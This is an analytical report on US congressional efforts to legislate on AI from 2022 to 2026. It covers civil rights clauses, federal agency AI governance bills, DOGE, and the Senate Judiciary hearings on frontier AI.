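| | 2022 bill, as approved | April 2024 draft | June 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on discriminatory use of data | Yes | Yes | Deleted |
| Impact assessments of algorithms | By the company | By independent third parties | Deleted |
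| Right to opt out of consequential decisions by algorithm | No | Yes | Deleted |
| Private lawsuits | Yes | Yes, with 30 days' notice for claims of actual damages | Yes, with 60 days' notice |

The two deleted sections had filled 13 of the earlier draft's 174 pages, according to The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed*. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told The Record that deleting them made the bill nearly impossible for civil society to support. On 25 June, 55 organizations asked the committee to postpone the markup and restore the sections. Some of these groups had already wanted a broader clause. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (2024) also asked for protection for sexual orientation and gender identity, which earlier drafts had left out.

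It is unclear who demanded the deletion. In *A view from DC*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that it was too early to be certain, but that Politico had reported serious opposition to the earlier draft among House Republican leaders at about the time the new one appeared. Republicans most likely asked for the deletion, since it matched what they wanted, but Pallone accepted it. He had not clearly backed the earlier drafts, and he signed on to this one, which also added protections for children and teenagers. Joe Jones, the IAPP's research director, told The Record that the deletion was probably "horse trading".

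If it was a trade, it failed when the markup was canceled on 27 June. A Republican staff member announced the cancellation five minutes before the markup was due to begin. IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise had arranged a meeting with the committee's Republicans the night before and left out McMorris Rodgers. Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, said that many of his colleagues on the committee were still wary of private lawsuits. Akin's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024), a law firm's summary, also attributes the cancellation to Republican opposition to the lawsuits.

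The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights presented the cancellation as a response to the civil rights groups' request. Pallone's reaction makes that harder to believe. He was the Democrat most likely to act on such a request, but he was angry about the cancellation and accused others of interfering with the committee's work.

Preemption remained unsettled too. Attorneys general from 15 states had asked Congress not to override state privacy laws, while business groups wanted Congress to override all of them. Removing the civil rights section resolved neither of the older disputes, so the section cannot have been the only obstacle and may not have been the main one. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

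### The Senate Commerce markup of July 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee took up 33 bills on 31 July 2024, including ten that DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) counts as AI measures. All ten had sponsors from both parties. The committee approved nine of them by voice vote, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against intimate deepfakes that Cruz sponsored with a Democrat.

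The exception was the CREATE AI Act, which passed the Senate Commerce Committee 19 to 7 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). It would have given a permanent legal basis to the shared pool of computing power and data for researchers that Congress had asked a task force to plan in 2020. The Democratic side had only 14 votes, so at least five Republicans voted for the bill.

The most important bill was the Future of AI Innovation Act, by Cantwell and the Indiana Republican Todd Young. It would have established in law the AI Safety Institute, which President Biden's administration had set up without legislation inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The bill would also have told the institute to test AI models, write voluntary guidelines and work with the national laboratories. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed it.

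Cruz, the ranking member, disliked most of this. Nextgov/FCW's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) quotes him saying that China was happy to let Congress do the work of "handicapping the American AI industry". Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* describes two of his failed amendments. The committee voted 14 to 12 on party lines to block one that would have repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The other would have required Congress to approve international agreements on AI, and Young was the only Republican to vote against it. Cruz also failed to remove the Safety Institute from the bill and to bar the president from regulating AI without explicit permission from Congress.

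But several of his other amendments passed. One of them became section 304 of the bill, in the text that the committee sent to the full Senate, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Within seven days of enactment, the president would have had to forbid every federal agency to "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" thirteen ideas. Nine are about race and sex in general, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist or that hard work is a racist value. The other four are about AI:

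- designing AI systems equitably, to prevent disparate impact;
- modifying input data for the same purpose;
- assessing a system for disparate impact or equity before using it;
- having agencies review input data to make sure it fits their view of bias or misinformation.

The amendment would have limited the advice agencies give, without repealing any civil rights law or preventing people from suing. A housing or employment regulator could no longer have suggested that companies test their software for unequal results, and the Safety Institute could not have included such a test even in its voluntary guidelines. The list also covers impacts on any "other societal classification", which might include party registration. If so, agencies could not have recommended the assessments that the House committee had wanted to require two years earlier.

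### Why Democrats let the amendment through

Democrats had the votes to defeat the amendment, as they had defeated the attack on Biden's order. They do not seem to have explained publicly why they let it pass, and the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, does not mention it.

Democrats seem to have valued the institute more than they feared the amendment. The amendments they did fight would have removed the institute, cancelled the president's order or limited his powers. Cruz expected Trump to rescind the order if he won in November, which would have left the institute exposed, so Cantwell had reason to get it into law quickly. With little floor time left, she needed either Republican cooperation or a place in the NDAA. Democrats could also hope to remove section 304 in later negotiations. Some senators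 may simply have paid little attention in a markup of 33 bills days before the August recess.

They got neither. Cantwell formally reported the bill on 18 December 2024, sixteen days before the Congress ended, and both it and the CREATE AI Act lapsed. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Young and Cantwell tried again in February 2026 with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. Their new bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would put CAISI into law. It has no equivalent of section 304. It also omits a duty in the original 2024 bill, which told the institute to write guidelines on keeping AI systems from violating "privacy rights or other rights". The sponsors seem to have kept their coalition by avoiding the subject. Trump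 had also made section 304 less necessary in April 2025, when he ordered agencies to avoid disparate impact liability as far as the law allowed.

### Old law for new tools, or a contested idea of equity

Supporters of the clause argue that a company should not escape civil rights law by handing a decision to software. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said in written testimony to the House subcommittee in June 2022 that everyone has a right to take part in the online economy free from "algorithmic bias, digital redlining, and pervasive surveillance". He also backed the requirement that companies test their algorithms (Brody, 2022). The Supreme Court accepted the disparate impact doctrine for employment in 1971. In 2015 it held that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact, partly because that law forbids making housing "otherwise" unavailable, and section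 207 used almost the same words.

Opponents can answer that the section did more than apply existing law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee itself wrote that federal law did not yet cover every discriminatory use of data. The section would have taken a doctrine that Congress and the courts had accepted for particular fields, such as jobs and housing, and extended it to most of commerce.

They also object on a deeper level. Because groups differ in income, credit history and much else, an accurate model can produce unequal results, and evening them out may mean treating individuals differently because of their race. Many Americans regard that as discrimination in itself. The clause openly allowed it in an exception for diversifying an applicant pool, and the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions a year after the committee's vote.

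There is also no single neutral measure of fairness. The developer of the risk scores that Robin Kelly criticized in 2018 defended them by saying that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Researchers then proved that when the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot meet this standard and also make errors equally often for both groups. An agency that tells developers to prevent disparate impact therefore has to make a political choice between such measures. Cruz's fourth item on AI raises a separate free speech concern, that a government that checks training data for "misinformation" could use the power to promote its own opinions.

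These arguments are stronger against adjusting a system's results than against measuring them. Someone who opposes racial balancing might still want to know whether a lending model turns away qualified Black borrowers. Disparate impact law does not require equal results either, since a company can defend a practice by showing that its business needs it. Section 304 would have banned advice to measure as well as advice to adjust. Still, a company that has to report its numbers to the FTC every year may well adjust its system's results to avoid trouble, so measuring and adjusting are harder to separate in practice.

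### Whether ChatGPT caused the split

The clause passed with Republican votes four months before ChatGPT's release and was dropped nineteen months after it. The dates alone do not show whether the release contributed, because between the two events Republicans also won the House, the Supreme Court ruled on race-conscious college admissions, and Republican-led states began restricting diversity programs.

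The text of Cruz's amendment is better evidence. Its nine general items closely follow a list of "divisive concepts" in an executive order that Trump signed in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, to restrict diversity training. The order did not concern AI, and Biden revoked it on his first day in office. Cruz, or whoever drafted the amendment, added four items on AI to the existing list.

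The same dispute also affected bills that were not about AI. In July 2023 House Republicans added amendments against diversity programs to the NDAA, which usually passes with large majorities from both parties, and the House passed it by only 219 to 210.

Nine of the ten other AI bills at the July 2024 markup passed without a recorded vote, which suggests that ChatGPT had not turned AI itself into a partisan subject. On the same day, HSGAC approved a bill on agencies' use of AI that retained some civil rights wording, and some Republicans voted for it.

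Some evidence does point to ChatGPT. Cruz also attacked the Safety Institute, international agreements and environmental assessments, none of which has much to do with diversity. He was objecting to AI regulation in general, and there was far more of it after 2022. Biden's October 2023 executive order was largely a response to the new models, and it included equity and civil rights among its guiding principles. Chatbots and image generators also gave conservatives examples to cite. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it drew racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms.

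The objection to civil rights clauses therefore probably came from the dispute over diversity, and ChatGPT created many more places to apply it. A cleaner test would compare a civil rights clause in an AI bill with one in a non-AI bill taken up by the same committee in the same year, but the two commerce committees did not provide such a pair. Since then, support for the clause has come mostly from Democrats. In December 2025 they reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which would ban algorithmic discrimination in fields such as jobs, housing and health care (Government Executive, 2025). They were responding partly to the threat that Congress would stop states from regulating such uses of AI.

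## Rules for federal agencies' use of AI after ChatGPT

While the commerce committees debated companies' obligations to the public, the two oversight committees worked on how federal agencies should use AI. Members had agreed easily on this subject since 2018. In March 2024, House Oversight approved a bill on it 36 to 3. Four months later, HSGAC, its Senate counterpart, approved a separate bill with no Republican votes.

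### The hearings of 2023

On 8 March 2023, both committees held their first AI hearings since ChatGPT's release. In the House, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired the successor to Will Hurd's old subcommittee. She read an opening statement about the promise and dangers of AI, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The ranking member, Virginia Democrat Gerry Connolly, stressed research funding, training and protection against bias, much as Robin Kelly had in 2018. Eric Schmidt spoke about competition with China, while Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told members that the country lacked the laws and expertise to cope with AI.

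Gary Peters, the Democratic chair of HSGAC, had invited Jason Matheny of RAND, who discussed national security risks, and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who discussed software that wrongly denies people jobs, housing or public benefits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's nonbinding "AI Bill of Rights", also testified.

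In May, when the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held another hearing on the government's use of AI, Rand Paul, the ranking member, warned that agencies could use it to monitor and suppress Americans' speech. One witness was Jacob Siegel, a journalist who had criticized the government's campaign against disinformation.

Members of both parties distrusted the government's use of AI, but for different reasons. Democrats mostly worried that faulty programs would deny people benefits, while some Republicans worried that working programs would single people out for their opinions. A rule requiring agencies to disclose their AI systems and let people appeal decisions could help in both cases.

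### The House bill and its charters

James Comer, the Republican chair of House Oversight, and Jamie Raskin, its ranking Democrat, introduced the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act on 5 March 2024. Republicans Mace, Clay Higgins and Nick Langworthy joined them, as did Democrats Connolly, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, Comer said that agencies were already using AI to save money, and Raskin said the bill would promote "fair, just, and impartial treatment of all".

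The main new requirement was an "AI governance charter", a public document about a single system. Agencies would need one for every AI system that was high-risk or that used personal records covered by the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on government files about individuals. OMB would define "high-risk". The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024) lists what a charter had to contain, including:

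- the system's purpose, and the name and contact details of the official responsible for its outputs;
- who built it, and under which contract or grant;
- what kind of data the developers trained and tested it on, or why the agency did not know;
- a list of audits and risk assessments, and who had carried them out;
- whether the agency based decisions on it, and how people could challenge them.

Agencies had to publish an AI system's charter before they used the system. They could keep the charter private for national security systems, and could ask OMB for a waiver in other cases if they told Congress. If an agency used software to choose which disability claims to review, for example, a claimant's lawyer could look up the charter, see that nobody had tested the software on people with a particular condition, and call the official in charge.

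The bill also required agencies to tell people, in plain language, when AI had made or substantially informed a decision about them, and to offer a review that did not depend on the AI. Higgins had proposed this in a separate bill the year before. In a press release, the Office of Rep. Clay Higgins (2024) quoted him as fearing that the government would use AI "to control and restrict the American people". A clause stated that nothing in the bill permitted censorship of protected speech or unauthorized surveillance, which addressed the concern Paul had raised in the Senate.

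The sponsors worded the bill's civil rights provisions carefully. They asked OMB for best practices against discrimination that violated Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 "or any unintended consequence" of using AI. Courts read Title VI as banning only intentional discrimination, but a Democrat could take "unintended consequence" to include disparate impact, and a Republican could point to the Title VI wording as existing law. Elsewhere the sponsors called for the consistent treatment of all individuals "in a fair, just, and impartial manner". That is almost word for word how Biden had defined "equity" in an executive order on his first day in office, but the bill left out the word. Four months later, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee won an amendment against promoting equity in AI.

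Comer could also present the bill as a simplification, because it put each agency's existing chief information officer in charge instead of creating a new post, and it repealed overlapping parts of the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act. The drafting was flawed, since the bill told OMB to use a working group set up under a provision that the bill also repealed.

### Thirty-six to three, and no floor vote

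House Oversight approved the bill on 7 March 2024, two days after its introduction. Of the 20 Republicans and 19 Democrats who voted, three opposed it, so at least 17 Republicans were in favor. The tally sheet (House Oversight Committee 2024) is hard to read, but the three were most likely the Republicans Scott Perry, Lauren Boebert and Anna Paulina Luna. If so, every Democrat present voted yes, along with some of the committee's most combative conservatives, such as Marjorie Taylor Greene and Andy Biggs.

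The committee vote is a strong fourth step on the scale of support, stronger than the voice votes on most earlier measures. The bill did not reach the fifth step. The committee did not file its report until 18 December 2024, more than nine months after the vote and about two weeks before the Congress ended. CongressDocket, a bill-tracking site, lists no action after the bill was placed on the House calendar that day.

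Neither Comer nor the House leadership seems to have explained the delay. The bill probably didn't lack votes, because more than 90 percent of those voting in committee had supported it and passing it under suspension of the rules required only two-thirds. It may have lost its urgency. On 28 March 2024, three weeks after the committee vote, OMB issued the memorandum that the AI in Government Act had required, which already imposed safeguards on agencies' riskier uses of AI. After Trump won in November, Republicans could also expect to write such rules without bargaining with Democrats. By the time the committee filed its report, the Senate had little time left to act.

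### Chief AI officers

Peters began with a more modest bill, the AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment (AI LEAD) Act, which he and John Cornyn, the Texas Republican, introduced in July 2023. (An unrelated 2025 bill on companies' liability for AI has the same short name.) The 2023 bill would have given every agency a chief AI officer. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, these officers would write policies on how their agency designs, buys and uses AI and manages its risks, and a council of them would share what worked. The Senate text also provided for AI governance boards within agencies.

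HSGAC approved the bill on chief AI officers by 10 votes to 2 on 26 July 2023, less than two weeks after its introduction, MeriTalk reported. The Democratic side had eight seats, so at least two Republicans voted for it. But HSGAC did not file its report until September 2024. By then Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, so the bill would mainly have stopped a future president from abolishing the posts.

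### The PREPARED for AI Act

Peters's second bill, the PREPARED for AI Act, went much further. He introduced it in June 2024 with Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican. HSGAC's report, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024), supports the bill with examples of harm. An unregulated model had led doctors to deny painkillers to patients in severe pain with no history of addiction. A badly trained translation tool had contributed to the denial of asylum to a Pashto speaker from Afghanistan. Mortgage approval software had turned down applicants of color with finances similar to those of white applicants.

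The original text sorted AI uses into four levels, from unacceptable to low risk. Before the vote, Peters replaced it with a version that put most of the duties on high-risk uses, which leaves three groups in practice:

- **Banned uses.** Agencies could not use AI to infer emotions from faces or to give people social scores. They also could not sort people by biometric data and act against them on that basis, except to estimate age in child sexual abuse investigations.
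- **High-risk uses.** Agencies would have to test these systems before and after deployment, assess their impact, and consult affected communities where appropriate.
- **Everything else.** The council of chief AI officers would look for uses with extremely low risk that agencies could adopt faster.

The procurement rules would have required an agency buying AI for a high-risk use to get contract terms covering who owned the government's data, how the vendor had tested the product, and how harm would be reported. The vendor would have had to document its data sources and the system's known limits. No agency could have bought AI until it had a chief AI officer, and large agencies would also have needed a governance board. Systems already in use would have had 270 days to comply.

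The bill also made it easier for agencies to buy AI through two pilot programs, with contracts of up to $25 million and $10 million. CBO estimated that the bill would cost $86 million over five years, with $77 million for the pilots and $9 million for policies and reporting. Companies did not object much to the paperwork. IBM and the Center for Democracy and Technology endorsed the bill, according to the press release *Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill to Ensure the Federal Government*.

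HSGAC approved the bill on 31 July 2024 by 8 votes to 3. According to the committee's report, the Democrats Peters, Carper, Hassan, Rosen, Ossoff, Blumenthal and Butler voted for it, as did Kyrsten Sinema, an independent. Paul, James Lankford and Rick Scott voted against it. Ron Johnson, Mitt Romney, Josh Hawley and Roger Marshall were absent, so the committee recorded their opposition but did not count it in the tally.

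The trade press was right to call the committee's vote on the PREPARED for AI Act a party-line vote, because all seven Republicans on the committee opposed the bill. The bill's press release called it bipartisan because Tillis, a Republican, was a sponsor, but he did not sit on the committee. Neither did Cornyn, the Republican sponsor of the AI LEAD Act. On the scale of support, the PREPARED for AI Act reached the third step, sponsors from both parties, but not the fourth, even though the committee reported it.

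| | AI LEAD Act (2023) | House AI governance bill (2024) | PREPARED for AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Peters (D), Cornyn (R) | Comer (R), Raskin (D) and three more from each party | Peters (D), Tillis (R) |
| Republican sponsor on the committee | No | Yes, the chair | No |
| Official in charge at each agency | New chief AI officer | Existing chief information officer | New chief AI officer |
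| Main safeguard | Agency policies and a council | Public charters, notice and appeal | Testing and contract terms for high-risk uses |
| Outright bans | None | None | Three |
| Committee vote | 10–2 | 36–3 | 8–3, no Republicans in favor |
| Floor vote | None | None | None |

### What the Republicans objected to

Nobody spoke about the bill before the vote. The committee's report contains no minority views, the section where opponents usually set out their reasons. *Business Meeting on July 24 & 31, 2024* (Kilbride, 2024), the clerk's record, shows that Paul had filed seven amendments to the bill and Lankford two, but they offered none of them. An August summary on JD Supra (2024), a site for law firms' articles, reported that Peters had acknowledged "substantive concerns" among Republicans and promised to work on them, but it did not list the concerns.

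Paul gave only a general explanation that day. In a video of the meeting published by Forbes (2024), he complains during the debate on an earlier bill that the committee's bills that year would cost $10.5 billion in total, and says this is largely why "we'll oppose several of these bills". Cost probably explains his own vote, but it is a poor explanation for the other six. The committee voted on 18 bills that day, not counting bills to name post offices, and Paul cast the only vote against 11 of them while his Republican colleagues voted yes. No other bill had more than two opponents, even counting absent senators. His colleagues were evidently willing to vote differently from him, so something about this bill made them join him.

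Chief AI officers were probably not the problem, since the new bill repeated much of a bill about them that at least two Republicans had voted for a year earlier. Safeguards in general are not a good explanation either, because Lankford had sponsored the Senate version of the notice-and-appeal bill with Peters in 2023.

Opposition to the PREPARED for AI Act may have come from its new provisions, such as the bans, testing before purchase and civil rights terms in contracts, or from its timing. By July 2024 the Biden administration had adopted similar rules for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and the Republican platform, adopted two weeks before the vote on the bill, promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. Voting for the bill could therefore look like voting to make Biden's policy permanent. On the day of that vote, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee tried to repeal the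 order outright.

Later events favor timing as the explanation for Senate Republicans' opposition. In April 2025 Trump's OMB replaced Biden's memorandums but kept the chief AI officers and a list of "high-impact" uses for which agencies must test systems, assess their effects and give people a way to appeal. Much of what Senate Republicans had voted against survived under a Republican president, though without the language about equity. The senators may still have objected to putting it into law, which is harder to change than a memorandum.

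### Why the House bill did better

The text of the House bill was better suited to a coalition. It required agencies to disclose information and answer to the people they had made decisions about, which appealed to conservatives suspicious of the bureaucracy. The Senate bill required agencies to build new structures and follow procedures before they could buy anything. Republicans who wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly could see that as more bureaucracy, even though the bill included pilot programs.

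Sponsorship mattered at least as much. Comer and Raskin led opposing parties on the same committee and disagreed bitterly that spring over Comer's impeachment inquiry into Biden. Once they agreed on a text, members of both parties could rely on their own leader's endorsement. Peters had the same advantage with Rob Portman until Paul replaced Portman as ranking member in 2023. Peters could still find Republican sponsors after that, but they were not on the committee, so they could not vote there or persuade colleagues at its meetings.

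Paul was a difficult replacement as ranking member because he files so many amendments that they can wear down a chair. At the meetings where HSGAC took up the AI LEAD Act, he had filed 75 to a single cybersecurity bill, according to *Business Meeting on July 19 and July 26, 2023* (Kilbride, 2023). He forced votes on five and lost them all, which used up committee time but did not stop the bill. Like any senator, he could also refuse unanimous consent, which the Senate had used to pass the AI Training Act. Still, he was not the only obstacle, because the AI LEAD Act won Republican votes while he was ranking member.

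Timing also favored House Oversight, which voted before OMB's March 2024 memorandum and well before the party conventions. It might have lost more than three Republicans if it had voted in late July. The two committees differ in too many ways to estimate how many votes each factor changed. But HSGAC's own votes a year apart, 10 to 2 and then 8 to 3, both came after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that ChatGPT alone does not explain the change.

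While the bills were pending, OMB set its own rules for buying AI. Its memorandum *M-24-18* (2024), issued that September, set out how agencies should handle privacy, security and data ownership in AI purchases, with extra rules for generative and biometric systems. It did much of what the PREPARED for AI Act would have done, but only while the president supported it, which was about six months.

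### The Department of Government Efficiency

All three bills lapsed in January 2025. On his first day in office that month, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House team led in practice by Elon Musk, to cut spending and modernize technology. Hurd had set the same goal in 2018, and Comer had repeated it ever since. The subject was not partisan at first, and Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat on House Oversight, had joined a congressional DOGE caucus in December 2024.

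Within weeks, DOGE had become one of the main disputes between the parties. Its staff pushed for mass layoffs, canceled contracts and gained access to sensitive data, including payment and personnel records, at several agencies. In February, House Oversight Republicans blocked a Democratic motion to subpoena Musk by 20 votes to 19. The committee set up a subcommittee named after DOGE, with Greene as chair and Melanie Stansbury, a New Mexico Democrat, as ranking member. Both had voted for Comer and Raskin's bill a year earlier.

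In March 2025 Connolly, who had followed Raskin as ranking member, wrote to 24 agencies to ask whether DOGE was putting sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. He had cosponsored the 2024 bill, which would have required agencies to publish a charter for many AI systems before using them.

House Oversight held a hearing called "The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" on 5 June 2025. Democrats invited Bruce Schneier, a security expert, to talk about DOGE. He testified about the danger of taking data out of agencies and feeding it into AI systems, where foreign spies or private companies might get access to it. The other witnesses mostly described what AI could do for agencies, the usual subject of such hearings.

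The next day, ProPublica reported that a DOGE employee had built an AI tool to pick out contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs for cancellation. The tool read only the first part of each contract, and it valued some contracts worth as little as $35,000 at $34 million. A person still had to approve the cancellations. If OMB had counted the tool as high-risk, Comer and Raskin's bill would have required information on who had tested it.

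Efficiency lost some of its bipartisan appeal. In 2018 it meant faster service and less paperwork, which no member had a reason to oppose, but by 2025 it also meant deciding which programs to close and whose jobs to cut, questions that had always divided the parties. Democrats stopped trusting the people deploying AI in agencies, though they did not turn against its use there. Republicans had felt a similar distrust in 2024, when Higgins warned of authoritarian uses of AI under a Democratic president, and that distrust helped produce a bipartisan bill. With Trump in charge, far fewer Republicans had reason to press for disclosure.

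Musk left DOGE at the end of May 2025, and in November the head of the Office of Personnel Management said it no longer existed as a central body.

### Agency AI bills in 2025 and 2026

Paul became HSGAC's chair in January 2025, which gave him power over its agenda. That September, a widely supported law on sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed after he objected to renewing it without new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accused of censorship. He had also opposed the last broad bill on agencies' use of AI, and any new one would have to get past him.

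The coalition in the House also broke up. Raskin moved to the Judiciary Committee as ranking member, and Connolly died in May 2025. Comer remained chair, but without the partners with whom he had written the charters.

The White House has filled much of the gap left by Congress. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity programs as the main source of bias. This extended the fight over Cruz's amendment to government purchasing. In 2026 GSA announced a partnership with CAISI to help agencies test AI models on their own work before buying them. The PREPARED for AI Act had proposed similar testing tools. The two agencies needed no new law to form their partnership, and a later administration could end it just as easily.

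The bills that have advanced are narrower. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to approve the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, which would have NIST write voluntary guidelines to help agencies prepare their data for training AI models. Members accepted a Democratic amendment on privacy law by voice vote. Like the AI in Government Act, the bill imposes no requirements on companies. The Science Committee also had not spent the previous year arguing about DOGE.

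Other proposals had made less progress. The REAL Act, by the Democrat Bill Foster and the Republican Pete Sessions, would make federal officials disclose when they publish AI-generated content. In February, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the bill as introduced, with no further action. A long draft bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, dated April, has a section on chief AI officers that reuses the name of Peters's AI LEAD Act (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). The officers have existed since 2024 under presidents of both parties, but almost three years after HSGAC's vote, Lieu was still trying to give them a basis in law.

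Once Democrats lead both oversight committees in January 2027, they will have strong reason to demand AI charters and appeals processes from Trump's agencies, and Republicans will have less reason to help than they had under Biden. The Senate will also need new sponsors, because neither Peters nor Tillis ran for re-election in 2026.

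## The Senate Judiciary hearings on frontier AI and the Hawley-Blumenthal bills

The agency bills of 2023 and 2024 covered only the government and its suppliers. In those years, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee considered the harder question of whether companies should need a license to build the most powerful AI models. Its chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its ranking member was Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. They held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024, published a framework for legislation in September 2023, and in 2025 introduced a bill on testing AI models. The Senate has not voted on the framework or the bill.

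### Altman, Montgomery and Marcus in May 2023

Blumenthal opened the hearing of 16 May 2023 by playing a recorded statement that sounded like him, then revealed that software had cloned his voice and ChatGPT had written the words. He said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and pay for the harm they cause. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or like the atom bomb. He hoped it would be used for the liberty of the American people, "not for the power of the few".

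The witnesses wanted different kinds of rules:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested licensing and testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Later in the hearing he proposed an agency that could take a license away, along with outside audits. He also thought the United States should lead in setting international standards.
- Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and not for the technology itself. The riskiest uses would get the strictest rules, and companies would have to assess those uses for bias and other harms.
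- Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, wanted a Cabinet-level organization for AI and a safety review before wide release, similar to a clinical trial. He wanted independent scientists to take part, because the companies' own plan amounted to "Trust us."

Dick Durbin, the Democratic chair of the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the senators who backed a federal AI agency that day included the Democrats Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was more concerned with a national privacy law and with songwriters, whose work she suspected OpenAI of using without permission.

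Hawley first asked whether campaigns could use models that predict public opinion to steer voters, and whether companies would use personal data to hold people's attention. He later said he distrusted the idea of an agency because agencies tend to fall under the control of the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. His office's summary, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), highlighted elections and company liability.

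The hearing nearly passed without discussion of catastrophic risk. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman responded about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways.

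### Amodei, Bengio and Russell in July 2023

The second hearing, on 25 July, was much more about catastrophe. Its witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook (Digital Watch, *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, 2023).

Amodei gave the most specific warning. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts and found that AI models could already help with some steps of making a biological weapon that are hard to learn from search engines or textbooks. He expected that models might be able to fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply of chips and protect models from theft, to require tests and audits of powerful new models, and to fund research on measuring what models can do. In May 2025, less than two years later,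 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out this kind of help.

Bengio had recently concluded that AI might match human abilities within years or a couple of decades, much sooner than he had previously thought. He wanted licenses for developers, more research on AI safety, and research on defenses against AI systems that escape human control.

Russell wanted a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, a ban on algorithms that decide to kill people, and a "kill switch" for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. He also thought regulators should remove products that break the rules from the market. His proposals went furthest towards placing the burden of proof on developers.

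Blumenthal accepted that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he did not think anyone would pause its development. He compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Hawley pressed Amodei on what would happen to AI if China invaded Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, and on whether to restrict Chinese components. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) reported "bipartisan unanimity" on regulating AI, but agreement at a hearing is the weakest step on the scale of support. Blackburn wanted privacy law, Hawley talked about China, and Blumenthal wanted a regulator that would also do research.

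### The September 2023 framework

After agreeing at a hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal published a short five-point outline for a law in early September. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces it in full.

1. **Licensing.** Companies would register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license they would need programs for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit them, and state attorneys general might share the enforcement.
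2. **Liability.** The oversight body and private individuals could take companies to court when their systems invaded privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that protects websites from suits over what their users post, does not apply to AI. It would also ban certain harms directly, including sexual deepfakes and election interference.
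3. **Export limits.** The government would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights.
4. **Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Users would be told when they were dealing with AI. The oversight body would keep a public database that included serious incidents.
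5. **Protection of consumers and children.** People would get notice of important decisions made with AI and could ask for a human review. They would control how AI systems use their personal data, and Congress would set "strict limits" on generative AI involving children.

The liability point is surprising from a Republican because it would let individuals sue, including over civil rights violations. Nine months later, House Republicans' opposition to private lawsuits helped stop the privacy bill, which had already lost its civil rights section. The point on children was the vaguest of the five, and the senators later filled in part of it with a separate bill on chatbots.

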